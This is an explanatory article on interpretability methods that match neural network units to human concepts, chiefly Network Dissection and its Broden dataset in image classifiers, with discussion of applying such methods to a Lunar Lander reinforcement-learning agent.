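# Matching neural network units to human concepts: Network Dissection in image classifiers and the obstacles in reinforcement learning

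## What it means to explain a unit in a classifier and in an agent

A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers between its input and its output. Training sets the weights used to compute these numbers, but nobody assigns the numbers a meaning. One branch of interpretability research tries to recover such meanings one unit at a time. A unit is a part of the network that outputs one of these numbers, called its activation, for a given input. To explain a unit, researchers look for a concept, a human-understandable property such as "airplane" or "red", whose presence in the input goes along with a high activation.

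The approach was developed mainly for image classifiers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated it by comparing units with many labelled images, and many later methods build on this work. Agents that learn by trial and error often contain neural networks too, but far fewer people have tried to label the units in them. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) describes one such attempt on a simulated spacecraft.

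### Units in a scene classifier

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. According to *Lecture 5* of a Stanford course on computer vision (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), convolutional networks dominated this kind of task from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different architecture, have since taken over. Network Dissection dates from the convolutional period and relies on the fact that a convolutional unit's output preserves position in the image.

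A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of learned weights. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, a filter of 5 by 5 pixels covers a patch of 75 values. The layer multiplies these values by the filter's 75 weights, sums the products and adds a constant to get one number for that location. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits into 28 positions along each side, so the result is a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called the activation map. A layer with six filters produces six maps, or channels. Each channel counts as one unit, although it has one number per image location rather than one per image.

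*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the remaining steps. A rectified linear function, max(x, 0), replaces negative numbers with zero. Some layers then keep only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which is called pooling. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting stack of maps. As this repeats, the maps shrink and each number depends on a larger part of the photograph. The last few layers are fully connected, so each unit combines all the numbers from the layer below into a single activation for the whole image. A final step converts the class scores into probabilities.

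*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer outputs a map of its activation across the photograph. In a photograph of an airfield, the activation of unit 150 tends to be high over the airplanes. The network developed this detector even though its training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane". The paper also tests the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled object photographs. Classifying an image as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4 gave 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

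### The state of a lunar lander

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. In the terms of OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives the state, a description of the environment at that moment, and takes an action. The environment changes and returns a reward, a number that tells how good or bad the situation is. (Strictly, a state is a complete description and an agent may receive only a partial one, an observation. The literature often uses "state" for both.)

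Lunar Lander is a small task of this kind, in which the agent must bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad at coordinates (0, 0). Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation of the task in a widely used software library, gives the state as eight numbers:

| Component of the state | Range |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Vertical position | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Horizontal velocity | −10 to 10 |
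| Vertical velocity | −10 to 10 |
| Angle | −2π to 2π |
| Angular velocity | −10 to 10 |
| Contact of one leg with the ground | 0 or 1 |
| Contact of the other leg with the ground | 0 or 1 |

A state of (0.1, 0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.05, 0, 0, 0), for instance, describes a lander slightly to the right of the pad, a little tilted and descending, with neither leg touching the ground. The numbers are not in consistent physical units. An angular velocity of 1 in the state vector means 2.5 radians per second, so even someone who knows the physics has to convert the value before judging whether a lander is spinning fast.

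The agent has four actions: do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire one of two side engines. Its reward rises as the lander gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls with tilt and engine use. Each leg in contact with the ground adds 10 points. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100. In Gymnasium, a run counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. A rollout (also known as a trajectory or an episode) is one recorded run, from the random push at the top of the screen to the landing or crash.

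The rule by which an agent selects its actions is its policy. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state if the agent keeps following that policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action-value function, Q(s, a), estimates the same quantity when the agent starts in state s and takes action a first.

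Jiang and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which learns Q directly. Their network takes the eight numbers, passes them through three fully connected layers of 64 units each and produces a Q-value for every action. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Each unit outputs one number per state, not an activation map, because the network has no image locations.

### What a unit explanation claims

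An explanation of a unit has the form "this unit is active when X is present". For unit 150 of the scene classifier, X is an airplane. In the lander, Jiang and colleagues found that unit 19 is active, meaning its output exceeds zero, when both legs touch the ground. Of the recorded states in which the unit was active or both legs were down, 98.4% met both conditions. This is about as easy a case as an agent can offer, since the state vector already holds the two leg contacts as yes-or-no values, while its other six numbers are continuous.

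Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the goal of explaining a neuron as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. An explanation must therefore be right about both the inputs that activate the unit and those that don't. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), about 95% of the test images of snowy mountains activated a unit labelled "snowy mountain", but so did about 53% of the other images. The label is informative, but someone who inferred a snowy mountain whenever the unit was active would often be wrong.

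An explanation of this kind describes what activates a unit, but not how later layers use its output. Researchers have to intervene on the unit to find that out. In the scene classifier, at least, such interventions show that units with a recognisable concept contribute to the classification. Bau and colleagues forced selected units to output zero and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. Removing the four most important units, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

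Saliency maps are a more familiar kind of explanation, and they answer a different question. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced them as a ranking of the pixels in one image by their influence on the score of one class. Near a given image I₀, a linear function approximates the class score S:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to I at I₀

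If a pixel has a large absolute value in w, a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The saliency map displays these values as an image, using the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. For the airfield photograph, the map for "airfield" might be brightest over the airplanes. A reader could then see which region mattered for this one decision, but not whether any unit inside the network stands for airplanes or how that unit behaves on other photographs.

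The same calculation works for the lander. The derivative of a Q-value with respect to the state gives eight numbers, one per component, and may show that vertical velocity mattered most at a given moment. The method requires no concepts and no labels beyond those used in training, which is a great practical advantage. However, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, considered it unclear whether saliency maps usefully explain an agent's behaviour, and proposed using interventions to test the conclusions people draw from them. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, cites evidence that saliency maps can mislead and recommends them mainly for generating hypotheses.

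### Labelling by inspection before 2017

Before Network Dissection, people labelled a unit by running a large set of images through the network, picking out those that activated the unit most, and looking for what they had in common. Zeiler and Fergus did this with the nine strongest activations of each unit they displayed. In one case, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common until they projected the activations back onto the pixels and found that the unit responded to grass in the background, not to the objects in front.

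Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made inspection systematic. Their network, Places-CNN, had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. To find which part of an image each unit responded to, they covered one small patch of the image at a time, making about 5,000 altered copies per image, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They could then show people those regions instead of whole photographs.

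Crowd workers saw the 60 regions that activated a unit most strongly. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Three images that did not belong were planted to check that the workers were paying attention. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

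Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while many in later layers responded to objects. In the last pooling layer, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each responding most strongly to a particular type of lamp. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in photographs (0.54). But 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues thought these units might reflect incomplete learning, or might represent textures and parts, complementing the object detectors.

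This work made a good case that single units can have meanings, but its procedure requires new human labour for every network. The results are also hard to compare because the workers described units in their own words. Counting the units for each object required mapping these phrases by hand onto the categories of an existing labelled database.

A subtler problem is that workers see only the images that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit is active for the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" fit those three images equally well, so a worker who sees only them can't tell which label is better. The other three images favor "pet", because they show animals but don't activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) takes all six images into account. It divides the number of images where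 the unit is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true, which gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5.

Inspection would be even harder for the lander. The 60 states that most activate a unit form a table of 60 rows and eight columns, and few people would see a theme in it. Drawing each state as a still picture helps show position and tilt, but not velocity.

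### Three ingredients

Automated methods replace the worker's judgement with a search. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a general form that covers most of them:

ĉ = the concept c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D)

The function f is the unit, which maps each input to an activation. A convolutional unit produces a map of activations, which researchers either compare with the concept location by location or reduce to one number, such as the maximum. D is the probing dataset, the inputs on which they record the activations. C is the vocabulary, the list of concepts from which the explanation may come. Each concept c is also a function of the input, in the simplest case 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. The score sim measures how well f and c agree on D, and IoU is one of several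 possible scores.

Every method in this family therefore needs recorded activations, a set of concepts that a person or program can label in each input, and a score for how well a unit matches a concept. An agent may lack one or more of these.

The score is easy to apply to an agent, since IoU compares any two lists of zeros and ones, whether the entries stand for pixels or for lander states. Activations are also easy to collect by running the agent and recording every unit at each state. However, Yan and colleagues assume independently drawn inputs when they derive guarantees for the match, and consecutive states in a rollout differ only slightly. A competent agent also seldom visits the states that precede a crash, so a unit that responds to them may appear inactive. Larger and more varied samples of states can reduce both problems. Jiang and colleagues see the vocabulary of concepts as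 the main obstacle, because an environment may report a vertical velocity of −0.3 without a concept to describe it.

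## How Network Dissection labels a unit

By 2017, several research groups had published collections of photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials by hand. Bau and colleagues merged five of them into a probing dataset called Broden, with 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts that range from colours to whole scenes. Network Dissection treats each convolutional unit as a rough method for outlining one of these concepts, and measures how closely the unit's outline matches the concept's labelled region.

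Most of the experiments use AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). AlexNet is now outdated for new image classifiers, so its detector counts are mainly of historical interest, but the labeling procedure is less dated.

### The algorithm

Network Dissection first runs every image in Broden through the network and stores each unit's activation map, A_k(x) for unit k and image x. The network's weights stay fixed. In AlexNet, conv5 has 256 units, each with a 13-by-13 map, so one unit yields 169 activations per image and about 10.7 million over the dataset.

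The next step is to decide when the unit counts as active. Units differ in scale, so an activation of 20 may be ordinary for one unit and exceptional for another. Bau and colleagues therefore give each unit its own activation threshold T_k, chosen so that 0.5% of all its activations exceed it:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

Here a_k is the unit's activation at a randomly chosen location in a randomly chosen image. For a conv5 unit in AlexNet, this leaves about 53,000 active locations, or fewer than one per image on average.

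The activation map is much coarser than the labels, which mark individual pixels. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the map to the size of the label mask by filling the gaps between the original values with weighted averages of them. Each original value is placed at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence that value. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) warn that the enlarged map is off by a few pixels if the unit responds to something off-centre in its receptive field.

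All pixels at or above T_k in the enlarged map form the unit's mask, M_k(x). The label mask L_c(x) contains the pixels where concept c is present. The score is the intersection over union of the two, with the pixels of all images pooled:

IoU_{k,c} = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set. Some images in Broden have no labels for a given category, such as texture, so the sums for each concept include only images with at least one label from that concept's category. Otherwise, a unit that responded to stripes would get a lower score for responding to striped images that had no texture labels.

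The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its detectors cover. A layer with three dog detectors and one water detector has two unique detectors.

### An example on a small grid

Suppose the probing dataset consists of two images of 4 by 4 pixels, and a unit has activation maps of 2 by 2. In the first image, its activations are 8 and 4 in the top row and 4 and 0 in the bottom row. In the second, they are 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the same order. Eight activations are too few for a threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed, so let the threshold be 5, which only one activation exceeds.

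The table shows the first image after interpolation. In the last three columns, 1 means that the unit is active at a pixel or that the concept is present there.

| Row of pixels | Enlarged activation map | Unit active | "Lamp" | "Yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 7 5 4 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 7 6 4 3 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 5 4 2 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
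| 4 | 4 3 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

The unit and the lamp overlap in five pixels, and seven pixels belong to at least one of them. For yellow, the overlap is also five pixels but the union is nine. In the second image the unit is never active, since no activation reaches 5. Suppose this image has three lamp pixels and six yellow ones. They add nothing to either intersection, but they do add to the unions:

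IoU for "lamp" = (5 + 0) / (7 + 3) = 0.50

IoU for "yellow" = (5 + 0) / (9 + 6) = 0.33

The unit's label is "lamp". Pooling the pixels matters here, because averaging the two images' separate scores for "lamp" (0.71 and 0) would have given 0.36.

Real scores are much lower. In AlexNet's conv5, Bau and colleagues report an IoU of 0.13 for a unit labelled "car" and 0.15 for one labelled "road". The highest IoU among the examples on their project page is 0.293, for a train detector in a much deeper network. The airplane detector from the previous section, unit 150 of the VGG-16, has an IoU of only 0.09. A unit that is active at so few locations can rarely cover a large object, so a fairly reliable detector can still have a low IoU.

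According to Bau and colleagues, changing the 0.04 cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. Changing the activation threshold can change the label itself. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of active locations from 0.25% to 4%, and two of their units, one for paintings and one for horses, were labelled "brown" when the share was larger. The formula makes this likely because a larger mask overlaps better with concepts that cover many pixels. At the smallest shares, the method missed some objects. A label from Network Dissection therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, and its weaker responses may follow a different pattern.

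The label also depends on the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, a concept with no entry in Broden. A unit for the legs of wooden stools might get no label because the nearest concept is "chair", and the unit would cover so little of each chair that its IoU would fall below the cut-off. Keeping only the best label also hides some information. Bau and colleagues show a unit in the GoogLeNet network that is labelled "dog" but also responds to horses, and one labelled "airplane" that also responds to white ellipsoids.

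### Comparison with human labels

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues compared them with descriptions that people had written for the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The descriptions came from the 2014 study of object detectors. According to Zhou and colleagues, three people described each unit, and the researchers kept the most common description, or the one given with the most confidence if the three disagreed. Other raters then judged whether this description was valid. If they judged it valid, the unit counted as interpretable, and the comparison included only interpretable units.

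In the main test, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted, and a word or short phrase. They said whether the phrase described most of the regions. The phrases were a random mixture of human descriptions and Network Dissection labels, and raters did not know which was which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
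|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are worse at every layer, but the gap narrows from 45 percentage points at conv1 to 20 at conv5. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, which has few concepts for the simple patterns found there. For example, in the published figures, one early unit that people called "green" received the label "veined", and another they called "blue" received "sky".

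How often raters accepted the labels also depended on the type of concept. At conv5, they accepted 75% of the labels for object units and 86% for scene units, slightly more than the 81% of human descriptions they accepted for scene units. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the automatic labels but 96% of the human ones. Some disagreements are less serious than these percentages suggest. For example, people described one unit as "horizontal lines" and the algorithm labeled it "crosswalk", which is wrong as a general description but understandable given the vocabulary.

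The test has two limitations. The percentages exclude units for which people had found no valid description. With those units included, raters confirmed an automatic label for roughly 138 of the 256 units in conv5, or 54%. The raters also saw only regions where the unit was highly active, so the test, like labelling by inspection, can't detect errors outside those regions. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) later found many misses and false alarms when they tested supposed object detectors on whole classes of images.

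### The rotation test

It is unclear whether labeling single units makes sense at all. At each image location, the activations of the 256 units in conv5 can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. The point's position along any other direction in this space is a weighted sum of those activations. This sum also has an activation map, so Network Dissection can label it as if it were a unit.

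Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer's activation space match a concept, including those of individual units. There would then be no special reason to study single units instead of random combinations of them. The second is that few directions match a concept, and training aligns those directions with individual units. The first hypothesis was the default at the time because an earlier study by Szegedy and colleagues had found no difference between single high-level units and random combinations of them.

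The test replaces all the axes at once. Write f(x) for the 256 activations at a location and Q for a random 256 by 256 orthogonal matrix, meaning one with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The rotated representation is

r = Qf(x)

Each of the 256 numbers in r is a different mixture of the original units. Multiplying by Q keeps all distances and angles between points the same and changes only the axes. Bau and colleagues drew Q uniformly from all rotations of the space by filling a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then making its columns perpendicular and of length one.

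Suppose a layer has two units, with activation a₁ high over airplanes and a₂ high over trees. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the new units (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2. The first is high over both airplanes and trees, so neither label fits it well. The second is high over airplanes and low over trees, so it might still be labeled an airplane detector. In a layer with 256 units, each new unit combines all the original ones. Fewer units should then match a concept cleanly if the second hypothesis is right, whereas under the first hypothesis the rotation would change which concepts match but not how many.

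Bau and colleagues applied this test to conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The rotated representation had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. They also tried partial rotations, Q^α, which move the axes from their original positions to the random ones as α goes from 0 to 1. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number dropped in both, but further in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

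The rotation does not remove any information. In the example with two units, adding the new units and dividing by √2 gives back a₁ exactly. In general, let g be the rest of the network, so that its output is g(f(x)). A modified network can first undo the rotation and then continue as before:

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), and so g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

Rotating a network's activations and then undoing the rotation leaves its classification of every image unchanged. To test whether learning from rotated activations is harder, Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional part of an AlexNet, rotated its output and trained new fully connected layers on top. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they trained new layers without a rotation.

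These results are strong evidence against the first hypothesis, at least for AlexNet. Two networks can classify equally well while differing greatly in how many of their units match a concept, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a network's units will be easy to label. The test does not explain why training favours the axes, but one likely reason is that the rectified linear function acts on each unit separately, which makes the axes different from other directions during training. On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe interpretable units as a hint that networks are not completely opaque, but consider it unsettled whether such units show that a network has separated the meaningful factors in its input.

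The test does not depend on photographs. Researchers could rotate the 64 units in a layer of the lunar lander network in the same way if they had a vocabulary of concepts for counting detectors.

### Differences between networks

A common score let Bau and colleagues compare networks without asking people to inspect each one. They first compared the layers of two AlexNets, one trained to recognise scenes in the Places photographs and the other to recognise objects in ImageNet. In both networks, colours and textures dominate conv1 and conv2, while more detectors for objects and parts appear at conv5. This agrees with what people found by inspection in 2014.

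The remaining comparisons concern the last convolutional layer. Ranked by unique detectors, ResNet-152, which has more than 100 layers, came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes generally had more unique detectors than those trained on objects, perhaps because telling scenes apart requires recognising the several objects in each. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the counts for object detectors alone:

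| Network | Training data | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 84 |

The training data also affected which objects the units detected. Dogs were the most commonly detected object in networks trained on ImageNet. In those trained on Places, it was water for AlexNet and airplanes for ResNet.

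The ranking of architectures favors networks with more units. ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked highest. The comparison between Places and ImageNet is more convincing because it holds the architecture fixed.

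Other experiments changed the training task. Bau and colleagues dissected ten self-supervised networks, which train on tasks that need no human labels, such as adding colour to a grey image, solving a jigsaw puzzle made from a photograph, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained with labels. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, as expected with grey input. By contrast, a network that Zhou and colleagues trained to write captions had many object detectors, although nobody had given it a list of object classes.

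Bau and colleagues then varied the training of one AlexNet on scenes:

- Three repetitions from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors and nearly the same accuracy, 50.0%.
- Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Without it, accuracy was 49.2%, and the network had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.
- Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a common mean and spread during training. It raised accuracy slightly, to 50.5%, but significantly reduced the number of detectors.

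*Network Dissection* suggests an explanation for the effect of batch normalisation, based on the rotation test. If all units have the same scale, training may rotate the axes more freely, and concepts may then no longer line up with single units. The paper does not test this intuition directly. The explanation is also incomplete, since ResNet uses batch normalisation and still has the most unique detectors.

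By contrast, AlexNet gained many detectors when Bau and colleagues widened its conv5 layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers with an average over each map. The detectors also covered more distinct concepts, though accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. Either AlexNet could not separate more concepts, or more concepts would not have helped it to classify scenes.

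The team also followed units during training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps, each of which used 256 images. Some units changed their label during training. Two detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. Most of the other 117 switched to something visually similar, such as one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. This suggests that a label can correctly describe what a unit detects in one setting but miss the simpler visual pattern the unit responds to.

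Bau and colleagues tested each network on a new task by training a simple classifier on its last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions. Accuracy correlated positively with the number of unique object detectors in the layer. However, the most accurate network was the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places.

### Combinations of units

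The rotation test compares units only with random combinations of units, so a carefully chosen combination might still match a concept better than any single unit does. Bau and colleagues expected this, since earlier work had found concepts that aligned with several units together, and they presented their score as a measure of single units only. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best combination produced by a random rotation. The single unit usually had the higher IoU, but this comparison also used only random combinations.

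Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec* (2018), searched directly for good combinations of units. Their method starts with a concept, rather than with a unit as Network Dissection does, and learns a weight for each unit in the layer so that the weighted combination of the units' maps outlines the concept as well as possible. A single unit is the special case where all but one of the weights are zero.

Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts required several units and that a unit often helped encode several concepts. They also argued that focusing on units' strongest responses can favour cases that are easy to interpret but unrepresentative of the whole layer. For object concepts, they recommended combining 16 units, according to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023).

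This is consistent with the rotation test, since a unit can match airplanes far better than a random direction does while other units carry further information about airplanes. But it limits what a label can mean, because calling unit 150 an airplane detector describes that unit without showing where else the network represents airplanes. Net2Vec has its own drawbacks. It needs labelled examples to learn the weights for every concept, and it does not explain each unit. A researcher who wants to know what unit 37 does may learn only that it contributes a little to dozens of concepts.

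Later researchers used Network Dissection mainly as a point of comparison. *Local Concept Embeddings* uses it as a baseline alongside Net2Vec and calls its assumption of one unit per concept naive. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) also looks for combinations of units and uses Network Dissection as a benchmark. That paper reproduces the shift from simple concepts in lower layers to objects and scenes in higher ones. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more sceptical and points out that only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit.

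In 2020, Bau and colleagues, the original group, loosened the activation threshold from 0.5% to 1% of locations. They still gave each unit its own threshold, scored it by IoU and chose the best concept, with the same cut-off of 0.04. In the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16, units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. Two layers earlier, they matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts. The procedure also worked on a network that generates images of kitchens, where a middle layer, rather than the last, had the most object and part detectors.

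The largest change in the 2020 version was to take labels from a segmentation model, a separate network trained to mark where each concept appears in an image, instead of from masks drawn by people. This extended the vocabulary to 1,825 concepts and let the researchers dissect a network on photographs that nobody had labelled by hand.

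## The labelled images these methods need and what can replace them

The 2020 version of Network Dissection still depends on human labels. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that its segmentation model was trained on densely labelled images and can mark only the concepts in that training data. Several later methods need fewer or no human labels for the probing images, but each relies on another source of information about what a photograph shows.

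### A concept as a table

The matching methods treat a concept as a function that is 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. For photographs, Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, evaluate this function at each pixel. Such a true-or-false function is also known as a predicate. For most concepts, nobody can write this function down as a rule, since no short formula takes pixel values and decides whether they belong to a cat. But people can evaluate it by looking. Someone who outlines the cats in a photograph has recorded the value of the function "cat" at every pixel. A labelled dataset does this for many photographs and concepts, so it amounts to a table with a row for each location and a column for each concept:

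| Location | "cat" | "leg" | "black" | "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, a pixel on the cat's front leg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph 1, a pixel on the cat's white chest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph 2, a pixel in a lake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A unit's mask is one more column of zeros and ones, which IoU compares with each concept's column.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of research on concepts inside networks, lists 224 by 224 pixels as one of Broden's three image sizes. At that size, the full table would have about 3.2 billion rows, and someone would still have to look at each new photograph before the table could include it.

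### What Broden contains

The table below gives the number of concepts in each of Broden's categories, their source collections and the average number of images per concept. Bau and colleagues generated the colour labels by computer.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images | Label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | Pixels |
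| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | Pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | Pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | Generated | 59,250 | Pixels |

Scenes and textures have no outlines, so every pixel of a photograph labelled "kitchen" counts as kitchen.

The collections used different naming schemes. Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym, so that every concept corresponds to an English word, and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". A black pixel with the Pascal-Part label "left front cat leg" therefore has three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black". They also excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and left out concepts with fewer than ten images.

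The six categories add up to 1,376 concepts, but Zhou and colleagues give the total as 1,197. Neither group explains the difference. Some names probably count in two categories. In Bau and colleagues' published code for building Broden, objects and parts from ADE share one list of names, whereas scenes and colours get a suffix that keeps them separate. A word like "door" could therefore count once as an object and once as a part, but only once in the total. There would have to be 179 such repeats to account for the whole difference.

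Colour is the only category that a rule can label. The code looks up the red, green and blue values of each pixel and assigns the most probable of eleven colour names, using probabilities that other researchers derived from pictures on Google Images. This rule works for any photograph. It can divide the continuous range of red, green and blue values into named regions because people already share names for those regions.

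### What the labels have to provide

A unit can get a sensible label only if the vocabulary includes the right concept and people agree on what concepts are called. Each concept needs enough examples, with masks about as fine as the regions where the unit is active. The images also need to resemble those on which the network was trained.

When annotators use different names for the same thing, they split one concept into two. Suppose they outlined every sofa but labelled half of them "sofa" and the other half "couch". A unit that matched every sofa exactly would have an IoU of only 0.5 with either label. Merging synonyms fixes the obvious cases. Xiao and colleagues went further in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018). They revised Broden to train their own network, and removed objects and parts by hand where the concepts were inconsistent.

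How finely the images are labelled limits the score in a similar way. If a unit is active on 5% of the pixels in every kitchen photograph and nowhere else, its IoU with "kitchen" is only 0.05, barely above the cut-off of 0.04, because the label covers the whole photograph. The vocabulary can also be too coarse. Broden lacks ImageNet's class names, so a unit that detects a single breed of dog can at best be labelled "dog".

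Many concepts in Broden have few examples. When a concept has only ten images, one or two labelling errors can change the score considerably. Xiao and colleagues raised the minimum for parts to 20 images. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) describes classifiers trained to recognise individual concepts and sets the minimum at 1,000 examples, which only about 200 of Broden's concepts meet.

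An unsuitable set of images can produce labels that look convincing but have nothing to do with the network's task. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, examined a network trained to tell bird species apart. Its bird photographs had no suitable masks, so for comparison they also probed the network with ADE20K, a version of the scene collection in Broden. The concepts that best matched the units' strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, neither of which occurs in the bird dataset. These scores are excellent by the standards of Network Dissection, so a high IoU does not rule out this error.

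A missing concept is harder to notice. Mu and Andreas studied a scene classifier and described each unit by a logical formula over Broden's concepts, a method that the next section explains. The best formula for one unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects are not closely related in meaning, but Mu and Andreas concluded by looking at the images that the unit detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, just as it has none for the corner of a room. The interpretation is plausible, but nobody can calculate how well the concept fits the unit without masks for vertical rails.

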